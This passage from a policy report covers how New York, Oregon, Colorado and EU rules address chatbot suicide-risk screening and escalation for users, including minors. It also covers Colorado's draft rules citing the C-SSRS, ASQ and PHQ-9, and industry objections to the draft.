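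An operator can hardly judge whether a threat is credible and imminent without knowing about plans and intent. But the same law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, with an exception for regulated medical devices. The statute does not expressly exempt screening, although screening is not diagnosis. The law also requires a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified version, and a before-and-after count of required questions would fit well in that assessment.

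LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that another new law, in New York, bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including encouragement of self-harm, starting in January 2027. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI and restricts manipulative systems, but it contains no specific duty to ask about suicide.

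From January 2027, Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) will require more than a referral. Operators must use clinical best practices to establish how a chatbot provides "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis contacts. Good clinical practice would surely include asking about plans and immediate danger. But the duty begins only after the user has expressed such thoughts repeatedly, so it doesn't cover someone who only hints at them.

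Colorado may come closest to requiring the questions. Its Chatbot Safety Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state published draft rules to implement it in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) names the C-SSRS, the ASQ and the ninth item of the PHQ-9 as examples of the evidence-based methods operators would use to identify severe cases that need escalation. An operator might still argue that it complies if a classifier sorts users' own words into the C-SSRS categories without asking them anything.

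The draft would also require operators to report their total number of conversations and the share of referrals that involved real risk, which corresponds to the 15% in the detector example. They would have to describe how they find cases their protocols miss and how they check that the protocols still work after the service changes. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that several provisions of that draft go beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.
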